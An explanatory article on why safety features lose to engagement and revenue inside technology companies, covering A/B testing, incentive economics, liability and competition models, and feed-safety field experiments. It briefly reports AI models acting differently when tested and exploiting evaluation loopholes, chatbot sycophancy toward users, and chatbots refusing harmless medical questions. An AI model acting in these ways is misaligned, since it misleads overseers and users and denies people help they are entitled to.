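# Why safety features lose to revenue and growth inside technology companies

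## What it means for a safety feature to lose

A safety feature is a part of a product, a default setting or a model behaviour whose main purpose is to reduce harm to users or other people. Examples include limits on messages from strangers to teenagers, filters for scam advertisements, and training that keeps a chatbot from agreeing with a user's delusions. A safety feature loses when a company knows about it and could provide it, but provides less of it than the people who proposed it wanted, or none. This definition applies whatever the company's motive. The usual explanation is that the feature lowers a number the company judges itself by, such as daily users or revenue, but the main dispute is over how often that explanation is right.

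Much of the detailed evidence is about social media companies, especially Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, whose internal documents have become public through leaks and lawsuits. AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also test changes on users before launch, but outsiders know less about how they make decisions.

### How a company decides on a change

When a product team proposes a change, such as a new button, a different ranking of posts or a new version of a model, it runs an A/B test. Randomly chosen users get the change, and analysts compare them with users who do not. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a simple case. A company measures conversion, the share of users who buy, and computes the lift, which is the conversion rate with the new feature divided by the rate without it, minus one. If 5.0 per cent of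 users buy without the feature and 5.1 per cent buy with it, the lift is 2 per cent. The company launches the feature if the analysts are confident that the gain is more than chance.

Large companies do this constantly. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 16,871 experiments on live traffic in 2023, usually starting with 0.1 per cent of people, and 4,781 launches.

The analysts look first at the core metrics, the few numbers by which a company judges products and staff. Many of them measure engagement, meaning how much people use a product, counted in visits, time, messages or reactions. Another common one is retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. At a company funded by advertising, these metrics are closely tied to revenue. For the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 3.56 billion daily users, 19 per cent more ad impressions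 than a year earlier, a 12 per cent higher average price per ad, and 33 per cent more revenue. The growth in impressions and price together matches the growth in revenue (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). This is consistent with Meta getting about 98 per cent of its revenue from advertising, the share that Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) cites in support of a shareholder proposal. A feature that makes people close the app sooner reduces the number of ads they see, and so reduces revenue unless the price per ad rises to compensate.

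Companies that run many tests rely on decision rules, which are fixed procedures for turning a result into a launch or a rejection. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), written from inside Netflix, which runs thousands of tests a year, describes the common ones. The main goal is a "north star" metric such as long-term retention or revenue. It moves slowly, so teams often base decisions on a proxy that responds within a short test, typically engagement. Guardrail metrics, such as app crashes or calls to customer service, can stop a launch if they get worse. Many firms also launch a change only if it beats the existing product by a statistically significant margin.

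Under this last rule, a safety feature that has no effect on the chosen metric fails, just as a feature that loses money does. Using a proxy makes the problem worse. Chou and colleagues warn that a change can raise the proxy without raising the north star, even when the two are strongly correlated. Conversely, a safety feature could fail on engagement without hurting retention.

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) puts the weighing into a formula. The experimenter picks n success metrics, estimates the effect w of the change on each, and gives each a weight λ according to what the business prefers. Leaving aside the costs of launching or rolling back, the change is then worth

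λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ

A company that does not want a metric to fall can give it a very large weight, which makes it a guardrail. The method can therefore account for safety. For example, a platform could add harassment reports to the list and weight them heavily. But a harm that nobody has put on the list is not counted in the sum.

After the test, people weigh the result in a launch review. At Google, engineers, analysts, and legal and privacy experts review each Search change, and the stated rule is to launch only what the company can show is better for people. Companies also make a business decision about how much say the cautious reviewers get. Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* that Meta had reduced the influence of its privacy teams. Executives said the teams' reviews slowed launches.

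OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the chatbot version of this process. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts or the user's interest. In spring 2025 the company ran automated tests of each new model's abilities, had experienced staff talk to it (“vibe checks”), and ran safety tests. It then tried the model on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, though it promised to let such problems block launches in future. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks a model must meet before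 release.

AI agents now run parts of the cycle. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes agents that propose changes to the feed, write the code and judge the A/B tests. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes, for a gain of 0.561 per cent in time on the app and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. The system's guardrails are each business line's own core metrics plus a few measures of stability. Severe damage to one of these blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to human review, where it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough. A harm that these metrics don't measure would not trigger a review.

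Pay gives senior staff a stake in the same numbers. For 2025, Meta (2026) calculated its top executives' bonuses by multiplying salary by a target of 200 per cent and then by a company performance percentage, which a committee of directors set at 115. (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, takes no bonus.) Progress on "societal issues related to our business" was one of four official priorities, none of which had a specific weight. The directors said they had considered results on all four, but the specific reasons they gave were revenue growth of 22 per cent, growth and engagement across the apps, new wearable devices, and the hiring of AI talent.

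The evidence is thinner for ordinary employees. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, said the company tied staff bonuses to "meaningful social interaction", an engagement metric (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*). Facebook replied that it disagreed with her account of many issues and that she had never attended a decision-making meeting (BBC, 2021). It is even harder to tell from outside how much promotions depend on such metrics.

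### The ways to lose

A refusal at the launch review is only one way for a feature to lose. Seven ways, each with a hypothetical case:

- Nobody builds it. A designer suggests hiding follower counts from children, and no engineer ever gets the time.
- The team builds it and the company does not ship it. A filter for abusive comments works in testing, but time on the app falls by half a per cent.
- The company ships it as opt-in, so that it works only if the user switches it on. A night-time mute for notifications sits four menus deep.
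- The company weakens it until it costs nothing. A warning that once filled the screen shrinks to a line of grey text.
- The company sells it as a paid extra. A dating app charges a monthly fee for identity checks on matches.
- The company understaffs it. Users can report fraud, and two people read the reports for a whole continent.
- The company removes it later. A chatbot reminds users every hour that they are talking to a machine, until a new version drops the reminder to lengthen sessions.

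In four of the seven cases (opt-in, weakened, paid, understaffed), the company can still truthfully say that the feature exists, so a list of a platform's safety tools is poor evidence of how much protection its users get.

A safety feature can be opt-in or default-on, which means it works unless someone switches it off. The opt-in case has had the most attention in court. In August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in a trial that a coalition of US states brought against the company. He said Instagram's optional safety settings, including a "quiet mode" that mutes notifications, were "designed to fail". He said most people will not switch them on, and compared them to an air bag that the driver has to turn on before every trip, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta denies the states'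 allegations. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, conceded in his testimony that teenagers had taken up one tool for limiting their time less than he had hoped, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). His concession supports Béjar's point about how little optional settings are used, but it does not show that anyone designed the tool to fail.

Understaffing is harder to spot because the tool or process keeps its name while the people who work on it leave. Georgetown Law lists a series of such steps at OpenAI, which dissolved its "superalignment" safety team in May 2024 and, according to the Financial Times, had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025.

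### Why the benefit is hard to turn into money

When a safety feature works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. Nobody buys anything because a scam didn't reach them, and the person the feature protected usually never finds out.

The harm that a safety feature prevents is also hard to detect in a test. Suppose a platform gives a new feature to one million users and keeps another million for comparison. If a serious harm would normally strike 1 user in 100,000 during the test, and the feature halves that rate, the analysts can expect about ten cases in the comparison group and five in the group with the feature. Chance alone often produces a gap that size. A one per cent fall in time spent would normally stand out, because every user contributes to that figure. Even if its analysts try honestly to measure both effects, the company can estimate the lost time well but has little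 idea how much harm the feature prevented.

Harm is harder to trace outside a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), private companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. If a teenager sleeps badly for a year, an app is only one of many possible causes.

An external cost is a harm or expense from a product that falls on people other than the company that decides how to build it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm and may never have used the product, while the user gets what he wanted. A company that blocks such images pays for the filter, may lose the user, and receives nothing from the person it has protected.

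Competition adds to this, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Even managers willing to bear the cost therefore have a reason not to go first. Some of the benefit does return to the company as money, for instance when people stay on a service because they feel safe there, or when a court makes a company pay for harm it could have prevented. For AI, though, Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can make developers pay for such harm. Economists have formal models of both the benefit that nobody measures and the harm that falls on others.

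### Three claims that people run together

"Safety loses to profit" usually contains three claims: that safety features cost revenue, that companies reject them for that reason, and that the rejection leaves society worse off. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

Finding out whether a safety feature reduces revenue takes experiments, ideally ones that run long enough to measure retention as well as engagement. A two-week fall in time spent is weak evidence about a year's revenue. It could overstate the loss if people are more willing to return to a calmer product, or understate it if they gradually leave.

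The second claim is about reasons, which experiments on users can't establish. The evidence comes from internal documents, testimony, interviews with staff and companies' own accounts of their mistakes, and some of it is more trustworthy than the rest. An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's case. Sworn witnesses face a penalty for lying, but they can still be mistaken or lack a full view. Béjar testified that at almost every turn Meta chose usage and revenue over safety, while Meta's lawyer told the same court that the company was sensitive to the risks and tried to address them. Neither statement is a finding by the court. Reasons are also hard to establish because a company can reject a feature by following a decision rule, without anyone in the meeting having weighed safety against money. Haugen's answer, as Ortutay and Klepper reported, was that letting metrics drive decisions was itself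 a decision by Zuckerberg.

The third claim requires data on the harm the feature would have prevented and who bears it, weighed against what users would have lost. A memo showing that the company acted out of greed is not enough, because a company's motives, whether selfish or in good faith, don't establish whether the feature it rejected was valuable.

The rejection of a safety feature is, on its own, weak evidence of bias against safety, because most ideas of any kind fail. Published success rates for A/B tests at several large companies range from about 5 to 35 per cent, according to *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025), and fewer than 3 in 100 ideas from Kuaishou's agents reached the point of launch. Some safety features do not work. Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his teams, full of people he respected, had solved none of the risks they worked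 on. He also acknowledged that Meta employs hundreds of people on safety, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current AI risk management practices work in the real world.

Other features work but take away something that people value. A strict comment filter also deletes insults between friends. People often hand tasks to an AI system for convenience, so a product that made them do some of the work themselves, to keep their skills up, would take away some of that convenience. The evidence against a company is strongest when its own tests showed that a feature reduced harm, users did not much mind it, and staff recorded the lost engagement or revenue as the reason for dropping it.

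## Economic theory: unmeasured benefits and costs that fall on others

Economic theory offers two reasons why a company might provide too little safety, even if nobody wants a dangerous product. First, managers reward the work they can measure, and staff who respond to those rewards neglect the rest. Second, the company pays for a safety feature, but other people get much of the benefit. The first reason helps explain why staff drop safety features, but only the second can show that society is worse off as a result.

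### Rewarding growth while hoping for safety

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated a well-known 1975 article about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because underpaid customers complained, while overpaid ones usually kept quiet.

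An A/B test can mislead a technology company in much the same way. If a filter for abusive messages is too strict, some users leave and analysts see their departure in the core metrics, but if it is too loose, most of the people harmed never appear in the data. A team that relies on the data will tend to loosen the filter, even if its members would rather not.

Kerr's list of common management follies includes hoping for a commitment to quality while rewarding "shipping on schedule, even with defects". He attributes much of this to managers' fondness for simple numerical standards and to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. But he also lists hypocrisy as a cause, because sometimes an organisation is getting exactly the behaviour it wants and only claims to want something else. This makes his idea hard to apply from outside. A company that talks about safety and rewards growth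 may have designed its rewards badly, or it may just prefer growth, and the bonus scheme would look the same in either case. If the company keeps the scheme after someone has pointed out its effects, that is stronger evidence that it prefers growth.

His evidence is also mostly anecdotal. In Broward County, Florida, courts paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases started and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr attributes this to the fees, but families may go to court mostly when a relative is badly impaired, in which case the rate would have been high anyway.

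Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such rewards can be sensible because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A technology company could likewise argue that growth needs bonuses, whereas engineers will look after safety out of conscience and professional pride. Whether this works depends on how a larger growth bonus affects the work they do out of conscience.

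### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave economists the standard way to analyze how rewarding measured work affects unmeasured work. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which nobody could score. Earlier models had treated a job as a single task, so stronger rewards meant more effort. When a job has two tasks, a reward also determines how people divide their attention between them.

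A small version of the model shows this for a product worker at a technology company. The worker puts effort g into growth and effort s into safety. The company can measure growth, and rewards it at a rate of b per unit of effort, through bonuses or promotion. It can't measure safety effort and pays nothing for it, but the worker cares about users and gets a personal satisfaction worth m from each unit. The effort costs the worker

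g²/2 + s²/2 + kgs

in time and energy. The number k says how much the two tasks get in each other's way. If k is zero, a day spent on growth makes safety work no harder. If k is positive, it leaves the worker with less time and patience for safety.

The worker chooses g and s to make bg + ms, minus this cost, as large as possible. That means adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

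b = g + ks

m = s + kg

Substituting s = m − kg from the second equation into the first gives b − km = g(1 − k²). Doing the same for s gives the full solution:

g = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

s = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

The reward for growth appears in the formula for safety with a minus sign. Take k = 0.5 and m = 0.4, and let the company raise b:

| Reward for growth (b) | Growth effort (g) | Safety effort (s) |
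|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

As the bonus rises, safety effort falls from 0.4 to nothing, even though the workers care about safety as much as before (m stays at 0.4). This is one reason to be careful about inferring that a company neglects safety because it hires people who don't care about it.

The result depends on k being positive. Some work helps both safety and growth. Removing fake accounts, for instance, protects users from fraud and makes the service more pleasant to use. If k were −0.5, the same rise in the bonus would increase safety effort from about 0.67 to about 1.07. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that the case for rewarding teachers for test scores gets stronger where the two kinds of teaching help each other. So the theory implies that growth targets hurt safety only where the two compete for the same hours, engineers or screen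 space.

The model also depends on people doing some unmeasured work without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point, and note that this assumption matters far more with two tasks than with one. If m were zero, the company would get no safety effort at any level of b, so the bonus would have none to crowd out.

### Weaker rewards, separate jobs and their limits

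A company that wants both kinds of work should reward the measurable kind less than it is worth. Suppose a unit of growth effort is worth p to the company and a unit of safety effort is worth v, and that it can measure growth without error. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward then reduces to

b = p − kv

If p and v are both 1 and k is 0.5, the company should pay 0.5 for growth, half of what growth is worth to it. Sometimes the best reward is zero, which they prove for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job, and who can shift effort freely between that work and finishing on time. The homeowner should then pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if punctuality is easy to measure.

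They cite fast food as evidence. Franchisees who own their restaurants typically keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of otherwise similar restaurants owned by the chain usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that the chain avoids rewarding its managers for current sales because the managers might then neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

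Weaker rewards reduce growth effort, and they increase safety effort only up to a limit. In the example, cutting b from 0.8 to 0.5 halves growth effort and raises safety effort only to 0.2. At b = 0.2 the worker has stopped working on growth, and safety effort has reached 0.4. Further cuts don't raise it, because a lower bonus gives the worker no reason to do more for safety than they already want to.

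The other remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, a company with two identical workers should give one all the hardest-to-measure tasks and the other all the easiest-to-measure ones. It can then give the second worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the first worker's tasks. This is roughly the argument for a separate trust and safety team, the staff who set and enforce a platform's rules against abuse and fraud.

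They admit that their model exaggerates how freely a company can divide up work, and that maintaining quality and producing output can't always be separated. This is a serious limitation in software. A safety specialist may design a limit on messages from strangers, but the messaging team has to build it into the product, and that team's bonus may depend on the number of messages sent. Splitting the jobs lets the specialist concentrate on safety, but the messaging team still decides whether to launch the limit.

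Rules can achieve some things that pay cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict staff most tightly where performance is hard to measure, and they suggest that this explains much of what people dislike about bureaucracy. A compulsory safety review before launch is one such rule, but it slows launches. The Meta executives who wanted the privacy teams to have less influence complained about this kind of delay.

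All of these remedies assume that the company wants safety, meaning that v is large. If unsafe work does damage worth 1 per unit but the company bears only a tenth of it, then v is 0.1 for the company and the formula gives b = 0.95. That is above 0.8, the level at which safety effort stops. With no safety effort left to protect, the company does best by paying the full value of growth, b = 1. Its bonus scheme would then reward what the company wants, so it would not contain the mistake Kerr describes.

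### When someone else bears the harm

The decision about a single feature can be set out just as simply. Suppose a safety feature would prevent harm worth H, the company would bear a share q of that harm, and shipping the feature would cost revenue R. A company that considers only its own money ships the feature only if

qH > R

Let the harm be $50 million, the lost revenue $10 million and the company's share 0.1. The feature saves the company $5 million and costs it $10 million, so it rejects a feature that prevents five times as much harm as it costs in revenue. The decision flips at q = R/H, which is 0.2 here. If the company bore more than a fifth of the harm, it would ship the feature without any change in its values. (Strictly, R should be lost profit. A chatbot that holds shorter conversations also uses less computing power, so its maker loses less than the fall in revenue.)

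Part of the company's lost revenue is money that would have moved from one party to another, not value lost to society, so we can't conclude that society loses $40 million when the company says no. Suppose advertisers take the $10 million to a rival platform, where the ads earn them $1 million less in profit. The company loses $10 million, the rival gains $10 million and the advertisers lose $1 million. Society therefore loses $1 million, setting aside any effect on users and on running costs.

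The effect on users can be much larger, in either direction. Many of these services are free, so their value to users hardly appears in revenue. If the feature prevented $50 million of harm but took away something users valued at $60 million, it would not be worth having. If it mostly stopped people from scrolling longer than they wanted to, they might gain from both the reduced harm and the reduced scrolling. The right comparison for society is between H and L, where L is the total value everyone loses because of the feature, minus what they gain elsewhere. Rejecting the feature leaves society worse off when H is greater than L, and neither number appears in the company's accounts.

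The gap between R and L can also make a company too cautious. If a chatbot refuses harmless medical questions, its maker may lose few subscriptions, while many people go without useful answers. When the company fears a lawsuit over a wrong answer, qH can exceed R even though L exceeds H. Kerr describes doctors in this position, who risk guilt and a malpractice suit if they call a sick patient well, but very little if they call a well patient sick, so they call too many well patients sick.

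### What shrinks the company's share

Bengio and colleagues single out harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace as a weak spot of private incentives. These kinds of harm reduce q in different ways. When harm is hard to trace, few victims can prove their case. If one victim in five can show that the product caused the harm, and one in four of those sues and recovers the full amount, the share of the harm that the company pays for through lawsuits is 0.05. When harm is diffuse, even victims who could win have little reason to sue, since a lawyer costs more than the few dollars or lost hours at stake.

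Delay makes a liability count for less because companies discount future payments. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a payment due in ten years is worth about 39 cents on the dollar today. In the example above, a company that expected to bear 25 per cent of the harm would ship the feature if it had to pay at once ($12.5 million against $10 million). With a ten-year delay, the same liability is worth about $4.8 million today, and the company would not ship it. The manager who decides may also have left by then. Fines enter the calculation as the amount times the chance of having to pay, and a company that weighs expected fines against the revenue from a harmful activity is applying the same inequality.

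Limited liability caps q. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the research on "judgment-proof" firms, which don't have enough assets to compensate everyone they might injure. A start-up with $500 million that causes $10 billion of harm can pay for at most 5 per cent of it, whatever the court orders. Trout notes that for a firm with large assets, this matters only in very large disasters. The expectation of a government bailout has a similar effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the remedy. But the problem is well documented, and he cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of it.

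A firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits, which gives it a reason to prevent ruinous accidents. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout describes, a firm whose main threat is such an accident may take even more care than is efficient, while a firm whose main threat is running out of money takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone. An AI start-up that is using up its investors' cash looks more like the second kind, at least until it becomes profitable.

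A firm's incentive to prevent harm also depends on who the victims are. Trout separates accidents that injure a firm's own customers from those that injure third parties. Customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it, so the firm bears some of the cost even without a lawsuit. Third parties have no such influence, so protecting them depends more on liability. Social media users fall somewhere in between. The product may harm them, but advertisers are the paying customers. A user's unhappiness costs the platform money only if the user spends less time there, so the platform loses nothing when a user feels worse but scrolls more.

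### Whether competition helps

A rival can raise q by giving unhappy customers somewhere to go, or raise R by taking the business that a careful company turns away. In a theoretical paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that competition between businesses that use AI generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The model has one AI provider and several businesses that build on its language model. Tsoy's example is a set of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. First the provider decides how much safety training to do. Then each agency negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much further training to pay for, and competes for customers. When a chatbot misbehaves, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The provider faces no direct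 penalty, but it can charge more for a safer model.

Each agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency pays for, n is the amount the provider pays for, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost from accidents that more data could prevent. The letters b and k had different meanings earlier. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less than the agency's own, and β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates.

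An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from the others. It counts those sales as a gain, although for the industry as a whole they are partly just a transfer. This is why each agency invests more than the agencies would choose if they acted together. The size of the effect depends on m, the number of agencies, and γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how alike their services are. In Tsoy's equations, the benefit an agency sees in lower costs exceeds the benefit to the industry by a factor of

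(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, investment grows with the square root of the benefit, so each agency aims for a total safety level about 53 per cent above the one that would maximise the industry's profits.

Tsoy compares what competing firms do with what the same firms would do as a group, which doesn't show that more competition means more safety. When the number of competitors rises, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of its training. With the same values of γ and β, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each one aims for by about 17 per cent. Firms can also aim for more safety than the industry would like and still aim for too little. Tsoy calculates a second benchmark that adds consumers' gains from buying the service, and in this five-agency example the firms fall slightly short of it. That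 benchmark still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider is more likely to invest too little. Its training helps every agency, but it receives only the share of the benefit that it can negotiate in fees. When the agencies also train the model, ρ is 0.5, and the provider captures half of the benefit through a subscription fee, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots end up equally safe, but several companies each pay for work that the provider could have done once.

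Set against this is the worry that a careful developer will lose customers to a faster one. Trout finds such a race for market share among the developers of the most advanced AI, and argues that it skews their research spending. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million. Testing costs $5 million. A developer that skips it faces $10 million in expected accident costs, but if its rival tests, it gets to market first and takes 70 per cent of the sales. The first developer's profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

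| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 45 | 25 |
| Developer skips testing | 60 | 40 |

The developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both skip them and earn 40, although both would have earned 45 by testing. This is a standard prisoner's dilemma. A developer might therefore agree to a safety rule that binds it only if its rivals accept the same rule, and some legal settlements contain such terms. Without such an arrangement, a developer has little assurance about what the others will do. Bengio and colleagues reported that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI by early 2026, but that most such efforts remained voluntary.

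The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what customers reward. In the race, customers go to whoever is first, and safety testing takes time. Both developers would test if customers preferred the tested product enough that a developer who skipped the tests got only 40 per cent of the sales, or if the expected cost of an accident rose above $25 million. In Tsoy's model, the customers are businesses that pay for accidents, so they want a safer product and will pay for one, and no developer loses sales by launching late. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training only brings the product closer to the balance of safety and usefulness that costs the business least, so it never makes the product less useful. This assumption leaves out the trade-off between safety and usefulness that A/B tests often appear to show.

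Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more data. The result so fits a company selling models to travel agencies or banks much better than it fits one offering a free chatbot to teenagers, or one deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Other research gives reasons why competition could either increase or reduce safety. In the studies Trout reviews, firms with very similar products compete hard on safety, sometimes to excess, while firms whose products have no close substitute behave more like monopolists and take less care. Competition reduces safety research when the research has a large upfront cost, because each firm then has fewer sales from which to recover it. Firms also invest less when rivals can copy the results. All of these conditions apply to some degree to safety training for AI models.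 Real-world evidence doesn't settle whether competition improves safety, at least for harm to third parties. One study that Trout cites found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Competition can reward safety only if buyers can tell which product is safer. Suppose a safe chatbot is worth $30 a month to a customer and an unsafe one $20, and that making a chatbot safe costs $8 a month per customer. If customers can see the difference, they will pay $10 more for the safe one, and companies will build it. If they can't, and half the chatbots on the market are safe, they will pay about $25 for any of them. A company that spends the $8 gets the same $25 as one that doesn't. So companies stop spending it, customers learn to expect unsafe chatbots, and the price falls to $20. Customers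 and companies would both be better off with a safe chatbot at $29, for example, but no company can sell one at that price because customers can't tell that it is safe.

In the research Trout surveys, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further companies tend to fall below the efficient level of care. Reputation can partly make up for this, because a company that expects to be in business for years loses more from a scandal than it saves by skimping on safety. But competition weakens that protection, because a company's good name is worth less when it has more rivals and their products are more alike.

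A trusted outsider can sometimes show buyers how safe a product is. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. The insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to get the ratings right, and drivers can read the ratings without knowing engineering. He adds that insurers seldom cooperate like this.

AI models are harder to rate for safety than cars because, unlike a car in a crash test, a model can behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A careful developer may therefore be unable to prove to its customers, or even to itself, that its model is safer than a rival's.

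Better ratings would also help only with harm that buyers want to avoid. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child would probably pay more for one with a good safety rating. But someone who wants to make sexual pictures of a colleague would use the same ratings to find the least safe image generator.

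## Field experiments: what safer feeds cost platforms

Researchers have run or analysed several randomised experiments on what platforms lose when they make social media feeds safer. The results range from a 35 per cent loss of time on the app to no detectable loss. Much of this variation comes from how much of the feed each experiment changed.

### Replacing the whole feed

The largest loss occurred on an Indian video app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. Kalra (2025) uses the pseudonym TipTop for it in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*. From February to December 2023, the company replaced the algorithmic feed of 2 million randomly chosen users with posts drawn at random from all those in their language. Another 6 million users kept the normal feed, and neither group knew about the experiment.

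Kalra's main estimates cover 231,814 of these people, who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Kalra counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to make people leave a discussion. In the first month, people with the normal feed saw 19 toxic posts on average. People with random posts saw about 5 fewer, or 27 per cent less. They also spent 35 per cent less time on the app, a drop of about 2.5 hours from nearly 7. They viewed 14 per cent fewer posts, so roughly half of the drop in toxic views came from viewing fewer posts overall.

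Kalra estimates that the company would have lost about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) of advertising revenue in the first month if it had given everyone random posts. The sum is small for such a large app because advertisers pay only 0.55 rupees per thousand views. At that price, it equals the revenue from 35 views for each of 200 million users. The estimate could be too high, because most users are less active than the people in the sample and have fewer views to lose. It could be too low if ad sales depend on time spent, which fell much more than views did. The loss would be a serious share of revenue either way, about 14 per cent if revenue follows views and 35 per cent if it follows time.

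Users who had been seeing the most toxic posts cut back the most. The top fifth viewed 23 per cent fewer posts of all kinds, and in a survey of more than 8,000 users they reported spending more time on other platforms. The bottom fifth didn't cut back, even though the random feed showed them about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10.

Kalra concludes that platforms will not willingly diversify their feeds, because they lose engagement when they do. That seems right for a random feed, but a random feed is a strange safety feature. Besides reducing toxicity, it takes away the greetings and devotional posts that many people open this app to find. The experiment therefore can't separate the engagement lost by showing less toxicity from the engagement lost by showing people things they don't care about.

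On other platforms, dropping personalisation has greatly reduced use even when it did not improve safety. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mostly by time. Over three months, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram.

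### Removing only the offensive items

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each compared 50,000 users who had a filter with 50,000 who did not. In the 2022 trial, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had already read it, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12 per cent. In the trial that began in November 2023, the Perspective software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and the filter hid those scoring 0.7 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent.

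Neither filter had a statistically significant effect on how often people visited, how many advertisements they saw or how much they posted. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering may therefore be a low-risk way to make offensive content less visible. Filtering didn't make people write less offensive content, perhaps because nobody told them that the platform had hidden their posts. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the two researchers kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish.

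A loss can matter to a business even if it isn't statistically significant. The averages and test statistics in the paper are enough to calculate how large a loss the 2023 trial could have missed. For visits, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.6 per cent to a rise of 1.1 per cent. For ad views, it runs from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 1.5 per cent. Ad views per person fell from 40.8 to 37.8 in the group with the filter and from 41.2 to 40.0 in the group without it. The best single estimate is therefore that the filter reduced ad views by nearly 5 per cent, though that difference could easily be chance. The trial gives much stronger evidence that filtering does little harm to visits than that it does little harm to revenue.

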